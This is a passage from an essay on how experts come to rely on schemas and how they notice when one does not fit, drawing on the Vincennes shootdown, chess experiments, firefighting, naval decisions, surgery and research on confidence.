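The inquiry suggested that once some of the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, they unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which it called "scenario fulfillment". It also thought stress and fixation on the task might have played a major part. Much of what the crew observed correctly did little to distinguish an F-14 from an airliner, because an airliner on this route would also leave Bandar Abbas and fly towards the ship. The plane's climb was better evidence that it was not attacking, but the crew reported that it was descending.

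The crew's expectations probably made an attack seem more likely from the start. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, includes a remark that nobody had expected a passenger plane in the area and that the navy was therefore "probably not prudent enough". But the airliner was on a regular route. The crew's training may also have contributed, if their exercises included attacks much more often than harmless flights.

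The inquiry could compare the crew's reports with the recordings, but it had to infer what they were thinking. Some later analysts proposed a simpler cause for the report of a descent. The tracking system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American military plane, which was descending far away. Someone who entered the old number would have read out the military plane's altitude instead of the airliner's. If so, the crew's expectations did not produce the wrong reading, but they may explain why nobody questioned it.

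The role of stress is equally hard to isolate. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same plane and judged that it was not a threat. His ship was not fighting gunboats, but he also used different information and may have had different expectations. Kahneman and Klein call the incident a catastrophic failure of expert decision making. Unlike the chess players, the crew that misjudged the plane had had little chance to learn from real attacks, so the case is better evidence about expectation under pressure than about a well-tested schema.

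### When circumstances change

A schema can also fail because the situation no longer works as it did when the person learned it. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's appearance hurt novices more than experts, but changes to its deep structure hurt experts more. The experts had built their habits around the old rules, which the novices had hardly learned to use. The experts still played better overall.

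A player can have the same trouble when an exception stops applying. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 players who specialised in a particular opening. In the first position, a well-known pawn advance was the best move. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the move, and nobody else did. Most of the others considered the advance and rejected it.

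These players saw the right move but rejected it because of a rule that had been correct in the previous position. All of them saw the positions in the same order, so the third may simply have been harder, but the experiment illustrates why looking carefully may not be enough. A person also has to know that the change matters, and may need new feedback to learn this.

Even accurate knowledge can mislead people when they apply it to a task where it isn't relevant. Jennifer Wiley (1998) gave people puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". A baseball fan may think of "home", because of home plate, but the answer is "glass". On puzzles designed to mislead in this way, people who knew more about baseball did worse than people who knew less.

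### Whether experts are more rigid

The baseball and bridge results suggest that expertise makes people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies took experts out of their own field, since knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles, and changing the rules of bridge makes it a different game. The objection is fair for the puzzles but less convincing for bridge, because real fields change too, and doctors are still expected to treat patients when a new disease appears. Another study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found that experience with liquids helped.

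Within their own field, experts have generally done at least as well as novices. Bilalić and colleagues showed the position with both mates to several players below Candidate Master level, and all missed the shorter one. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, equal numbers of experts and novices chose the familiar good move, but the experts played better overall. Hults and colleagues report a simulated traffic stop in which 58 per cent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 per cent of experienced officers.

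Among strong chess players, the more skilled were better at overcoming the familiar pattern. The grandmasters also saw the smothered mate first, but they typically found the shorter mate about seven seconds later. In the second experiment, the strongest players sometimes saw the best move immediately, so they did not have to overcome the familiar one. On the three positions that some players could solve immediately, the strongest players found the best move in 11 of the 12 attempts where they did not see it immediately, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

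Bilalić and colleagues explain this by how many patterns players know and in how much detail. A grandmaster has seen the less familiar solution often enough that it comes to mind soon after the familiar one. A Candidate Master knows the familiar solution just as well but remembers the other less well, so he can find it in the altered position but miss it when the smothered mate is available. An expert is therefore most likely to miss a better answer when she knows one pattern very well and its alternatives only slightly, as a doctor may after years of treating one common disease.

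## How experts notice that a schema does not fit

A fire captain took his crew into a house that had smoke but no visible flames. He was responsible for the ground floor, where he thought the fire had started. The crew sprayed flames that shot up in the next room, but they kept coming back in the same spot, and the water did not reduce the heat. The room was also unusually quiet, which the captain could tell because he always left the ear flaps of his mask open. He ordered his men out because, as he later told Klein and colleagues, the fire "didn't react normally". The fire was in the basement, and moments after he gave the order, the floor of the next room collapsed.

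The captain knew that his schema was wrong before he had a better one, since he learned about the basement only after he had escaped. After years of fighting house fires, he expected water to cool a room, so he found the heat strange when a beginner might not have.

The captain handled the next surprise less well. As the men left, they told him one of them was missing. He had sent this man outside for a break a few minutes earlier, but he believed them and stayed behind. He was at a window asking about the man when the floor collapsed, and he had to jump.

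He told the story ten years after the event, and he probably remembered it so well because the floor fell. Crews must also have left houses that were safe, or noticed nothing odd and been caught. To find out how well experts notice a misfit, researchers also have to study the misfits that experts miss.

### Six things people do with a frame

In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006), Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman proposed a general account of what happens when a schema does not fit. People fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data, according to *Data-Frame Theory*, a summary on Klein's website. A frame is the schema a person is currently using, together with the story or map she has built from it. According to the 2006 paper, she has some frame from the start, however minimal, and it affects what she counts as data. In *FOCUS* (2007), Sieck, Klein and colleagues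 divided the process into six activities.

*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes an incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, that illustrates most of them. An unidentified aircraft appeared on an American warship's radar at close range. It was heading for the ship at the speed of a military plane, and the pilot did not answer a radio warning. After two miles the aircraft began to circle. The ship's tactical action officer suspected an attack.

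| Activity | In the Gulf of Sidra |
|---|---|
| Elaborating the frame | The officer fills in the story: a Libyan pilot flew low and turned towards the ship to strike before it was ready |
| Questioning it | An attacker would have kept coming, but this plane is circling, and it is sending out no radar signals |
| Preserving it | The officer supposes that the attacker's radar has broken, which could explain both facts |
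| Comparing frames | The captain suggests an American pilot with a broken radio, flying the triangle that signals a return to the fleet |
| Replacing the frame | The captain accepts this, so the circling becomes a badly flown triangle |
| Seeking a frame | Nobody had to, because the captain already had one; the fire captain did not |

The captain was right, although his frame did not fit perfectly either. The plane's path was a poor triangle, and he explained this away by supposing that the pilot was flying badly. That was still more plausible than the officer's explanation, which required an attacker to circle in plain view of his target.

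Suppose that before the plane circled, the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of an attack. If an attacker would behave like this one time in 500 and a friendly pilot one time in 50, the odds fall to 3 to 10, and the chance of an attack to 23 per cent. That is too low to justify shooting but too high to ignore. The captain held his fire, kept watching the plane and got his weapons ready.

Cohen and colleagues would object to this calculation. They argue that nobody can picture or plan for a situation that is "70% hostile", and that averaging conflicting evidence can hide the faulty assumption that caused the conflict. The second point is sound, since the conflict led both men to think about broken equipment. But the captain planned for two possibilities at once, so he was relying on more than one coherent story.

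The six activities are easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to specify how each one works. Readers can't tell from their list whether a person who finds something that doesn't fit her frame will question the frame or preserve it.

### The quick test

Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996) propose, in *Meta-recognition in Time Stressed Decision Making*, that an expert first recognises the situation and then uses a "quick test" to decide whether to criticise her own reading of it. She should think further only if the delay is safe, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar or problematic in some way; otherwise she should act.

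The circling aircraft met all three conditions. It had stopped approaching, so there was some time. Shooting down an American pilot would have been a disaster, and the plane's behaviour matched no attack the officer knew. If it had turned and sped towards the ship, waiting would no longer have been safe, and the captain would have had to act on the most plausible explanation he had. Checking these conditions is a rough, non-numerical version of calculating when a medical test is worth doing.

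An expert who decides to think further looks for gaps in her explanation of the situation, evidence that conflicts with it, and assumptions she has not examined. For example, a plane that turns towards a ship seems hostile until someone realises that it is too far away to have detected the ship.

Cohen and colleagues found that less experienced naval officers were ready to shoot once their ship came within the official range of the enemy's weapons. Experienced officers gave themselves more time by asking from what distance this enemy had actually fired in the past, or whether the pilot would have to change altitude before firing. They also thought more about long-term consequences, such as an international incident. Both groups could see when a plane did not match a routine patrol, but the experienced officers were quicker to notice that it did not match an attack either. These findings come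 from officers' own accounts of nine incidents, so they are better evidence of how officers explain their decisions than of how accurate those decisions were.

The third condition is the weak point of the test, because a person with the wrong schema often finds the situation familiar. The chess players who saw a smothered mate did not sense anything unusual. Vidulich and Tsang mention the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214, who had 26,000 flight hours between them but did not recognise that their landing approach was outside the safety limits. The other two conditions are less vulnerable, because a surgeon can know that a cut is irreversible and that she has a minute to spare, however ordinary the patient seems. For decisions like that, it would be safer to drop the third condition and always check.

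### Seeing an anomaly and asking about it

Sieck and colleagues tested whether experience helps people question a frame. Their 60 participants were 20 laypeople and 40 people from a US Army command for information operations, which try to influence what people in a conflict zone think and do. Twenty-three of the 40 had nearly finished their training, and the other 17 had worked in the field. Their peers had named four of those 17 as experts.

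All the participants read about a real problem in Kosovo. American troops had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college, because a bomb had once killed 17 people on such a bus. To save money, the commander cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one, and then to a guard on the bus. Passenger numbers fell from between 60 and 80 a day to ten. The participants explained what they thought was happening and what else they would want to know.

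| | Laypeople | Trainees | Field experience | Named as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Asked why students had stopped riding | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
| Asked whether someone else was deciding for them | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

Nearly three-quarters of the participants identified the fall in passengers as the main problem, regardless of experience. But people who had worked in the field were about four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped riding. Even so, 12 of those 17 did not ask, and the 50 per cent of experts who did were only two people.

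The students' mothers had stopped them. The Americans in Kosovo took a long time to discover this because they assumed that college students decide for themselves. Only three of the 60 participants thought of the students' families, and experienced people were no more likely to do so. Experience seems to have helped people ask a useful question but not guess the answer, which in real life they could go and find out.

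In an earlier study described by Sieck and colleagues, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar gave people a simulated version of a famous genetics problem, with results that contradicted their starting hypothesis. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the answer, while those who tried to explain the contradiction usually did. The second group may have been better reasoners anyway, but treating a misfit as something to explain at least gives a person a reason to run a different experiment.

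### Slowing down in surgery

Surgeons do much of a routine operation without thinking about each movement. Carol-anne Moulton and her co-workers interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five surgeons perform 29 operations. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) describes how surgeons move from this automatic mode to a more effortful one. A surgeon may stop operating altogether or, at the other extreme, carry on while attending to a small difficulty, which the researchers call fine-tuning. Slowing down here means paying closer attention, so the surgeon's hands may move as fast as before.

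In *'Slowing down When You Should'*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) distinguish planned moments of slowing down from unplanned ones. Before a thyroid operation, a surgeon may plan to take particular care when she ties the vessels at the top of the gland, or may plan to slow down because she has seen something abnormal on the patient's scan. Unplanned moments arise during the operation, such as when a tumour turns out to be stuck to the surrounding tissue. The advantage of planning is that the surgeon doesn't need to notice anything unusual at the time. Unplanned moments depend on her alertness, and the surgeons in the study said that tiredness and confidence affected these moments.

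The researchers use "drifting" to describe a surgeon staying in the automatic mode when she should have left it. HealthLeaders quotes a surgeon who said that bile duct injuries always happen in easy gallbladder operations, and who recalled of his own case, "We were chatting". He may be right that easy cases make surgeons careless, but easy operations are also more common. If a surgeon does 900 easy operations and 100 hard ones, and injures the duct in 1 in 300 of the easy operations and 1 in 100 of the hard ones, she will remember three injuries from easy operations and one from a hard operation, although the hard ones are three times as dangerous.

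These studies describe well how surgeons shift their attention, but they don't show how often good surgeons do it in time. Moulton's team chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, and had no group of weaker surgeons to compare them with. People often notice drifting only when it causes an error, so nobody knows how often it does no harm.

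Experts may disagree about when to slow down. For a Toronto thesis, *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments* (2014), surgeons thought aloud while they watched videos of gallbladder operations. The Moulton Lab describes them as ten experts who had each done more than 250 such operations. At many of the moments when one surgeon would have slowed down, another made no comment. Watching a video is different from operating, and a surgeon may notice something without mentioning it. Still, if experts disagree this much, a hospital can't simply judge one surgeon's pauses by another's.

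### Letting go too soon

The opposite mistake is to abandon a schema as soon as one piece of evidence doesn't fit. Cohen and colleagues point out that in many situations no pattern fits all the evidence, so a person who rejects every explanation that conflicts with any of it will reject the true one too.

Suppose a correct diagnosis predicts ten findings, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being present. All ten will be present in only 35 per cent of patients. A doctor who drops a diagnosis at the first misfit would therefore drop the correct one 65 per cent of the time. If she waits for a second misfit, she will drop it only 26 per cent of the time. Waiting costs her little accuracy if the wrong diagnoses fit much worse. A wrong diagnosis for which each finding has a 50 per cent chance of being present would survive the second rule about one time in a hundred. (It may still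 cost her time, and one misfit can be enough if it is almost impossible under the diagnosis.)

Jenny Rudolph saw two mistakes among anaesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency, in which they had to find out why a patient was not getting enough air. Some fixated on one diagnosis and kept treating it. Others kept changing their diagnosis without testing any of them, so they learned little about whether each one was right.

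Highly experienced people can also be too quick to reject their own hypotheses. Dunbar watched biologists in their laboratories and found that the more experienced ones were more willing to give up a hypothesis that did not fit their results. But some very experienced biologists also discarded good data that supported their hypotheses.

A naval officer whom Cohen and colleagues interviewed did better by taking one hypothesis seriously and testing it. An aircraft approaching his ship from the direction of Iran was flying low and not identifying itself, which suggested an attack, but it was also flying slowly. He tried to think why an attacker would fly slowly. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but then he would not be flying in a straight line. If he already knew where the ship was, he would be flying directly at it. He might be searching by radar, but the ship had detected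 no radar signals. That left the idea that the pilot planned to fire blind, which the officer found hard to believe.

The officer held his fire and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the plane as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on his identification signal, which identified the plane as friendly. The officer had considered the possibility of an attack long enough to work out what else should be true if the plane were attacking. He could then reject that explanation for good reasons, and the warning gave him an easy way to check it.

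### Confidence as an alarm

People can question a schema selectively only if they have some sense of when it might be wrong. Koriat (2015) explains that researchers generally assume people use such a sense to control their thinking, as when a student decides whether to keep studying a chapter by judging how well she understands it. Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi call this kind of self-monitoring the "top manager" of the mind.

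The psychologist Valerie Thompson studied what she calls the feeling of rightness. She asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. They thought for longer and changed their answers more often when the first answer had felt less right. But the feeling depends partly on how easily the answer came to mind, and a wrong answer can come easily, as in the bat-and-ball problem.

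Doctors' confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and her colleagues gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55 per cent of the easier cases correctly and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A physician who asked for help only when she felt very unsure would have asked far too rarely.

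Training can raise confidence without making people more accurate. Sieck and colleagues also asked their 60 participants about an Afghan governor whom officials had seen meeting enemies of the United States. He turned out to be trying to build bridges between the factions in his province. At first, laypeople were 53 per cent confident that they understood the situation, trainees 69 per cent and people with field experience 71 per cent. But none of the trainees, and only 12 per cent of those with field experience, considered that the governor might simply be acting pragmatically. The experienced people were better at questioning the evidence against him, with 77 per cent doing so, compared with 45 per cent of the laypeople.

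Confidence is more useful for comparing one person's answers with each other. PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* describes research in which students rated their confidence in each answer as they gave it. These ratings predicted which answers to revise and which to keep, while a general rule to stick with first answers did not. Students taking an exam are not experts at work, but a doctor could use the same approach to decide which diagnoses to check first.

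Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. She feels unsure about 12 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. If she checks those 28, she will review 12 of her 20 mistakes, whereas 28 chosen at random would include only five or six on average. Her doubt therefore helps her choose which diagnoses to check. But if she checks only when she feels unsure, she will miss the other eight mistakes, which are among the 72 diagnoses she feels sure about.

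### Aids for questioning a schema

Experts sometimes feel confident when they are wrong, so they also need checks that don't depend on feeling unsure. An expert can state in advance what she expects to happen if she is right. The fire captain quickly noticed when water failed to cool the room, though he had not written down that it should. A doctor who writes "fever gone by Thursday" in her notes will find it harder to overlook a fever on Friday.

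Cohen and colleagues taught a version of this method to naval and other military officers. The officers built a story around their first judgement, including what should already have happened and what should happen next, and compared it with the facts. They also learned the quick test and an exercise in which they imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be false even though all their evidence was accurate. They had to explain how that could be, then find another explanation when told that the first was wrong.

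In one classroom example, two Iranian fighters circle their own airfield in broad daylight, which seems harmless. The instructor announces that the planes are hostile and asks the officers in the class to explain the circling. They suggest that the planes are waiting for others to join them, or distracting the ship from another attack. Then the instructor announces that the planes are not hostile, and the officers have to explain why the planes keep locking their radar onto the ship. The instructor can also use the exercise to test a plan, by announcing that it will fail and asking the officers to explain why, which is close to Klein's premortem.

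Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. In the first study, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 others heard an unrelated lecture. In the second, 35 officers took a longer course with more realistic practice, without a control group. All participants took part in simulations that paused for questions.

| | First study: untrained | First study: trained | Second study: before | Second study: after |
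|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence named at each pause | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Possible intentions named at each pause | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in the better of two scenarios | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

The trained officers named more evidence against a judgement without becoming less confident. In each study, they also agreed more often with the retired officer who had designed the scenario, but only in one of the two scenarios. The small rise in the number of possible intentions in the first study could be due to chance. In the second study, the officers may have improved partly because they had more practice with the simulator.

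In their questions, the researchers also told the officers to look for conflicting evidence. The studies therefore show that training helps people find such evidence when asked for it, which is easier than remembering to look during a real attack. The officers also learned several methods together, so nobody can tell how much the crystal ball method helped by itself. Cohen and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, in which people became less overconfident when they had to look for reasons they might be wrong.

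Practice with realistic scenarios may also help by giving people more knowledge. Phillips, a researcher at Klein's company, attributes an improvement after scenario training to a richer understanding of how an ambush works. If Phillips is right, the training helps partly by improving people's schemas, as Norman would expect, and not only by making people question their schemas more.

An expert can also ask a second person to look at the case. In the Gulf of Sidra, the captain thought of an explanation that his officer had missed. If two people each notice 60 per cent of misfits, and their misses are independent, together they will notice 84 per cent. But if they always miss the same ones, the second person adds nothing. The Americans in Kosovo had a cultural adviser who was a Serb by birth, but she did not foresee the problem with the students' mothers either.

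The averaged ratings of Goldberg's psychologists were more accurate than those of a typical psychologist, which gives some support to using several readers. But the psychologists made their ratings separately, and a colleague who hears the diagnosis first may read the findings the same way as the person who made it. So it is better to show her the findings and ask what she thinks before telling her the diagnosis. The surgeons who disagreed about when to slow down might also help each other in the operating theatre, because one may notice a danger while the other is still working automatically.
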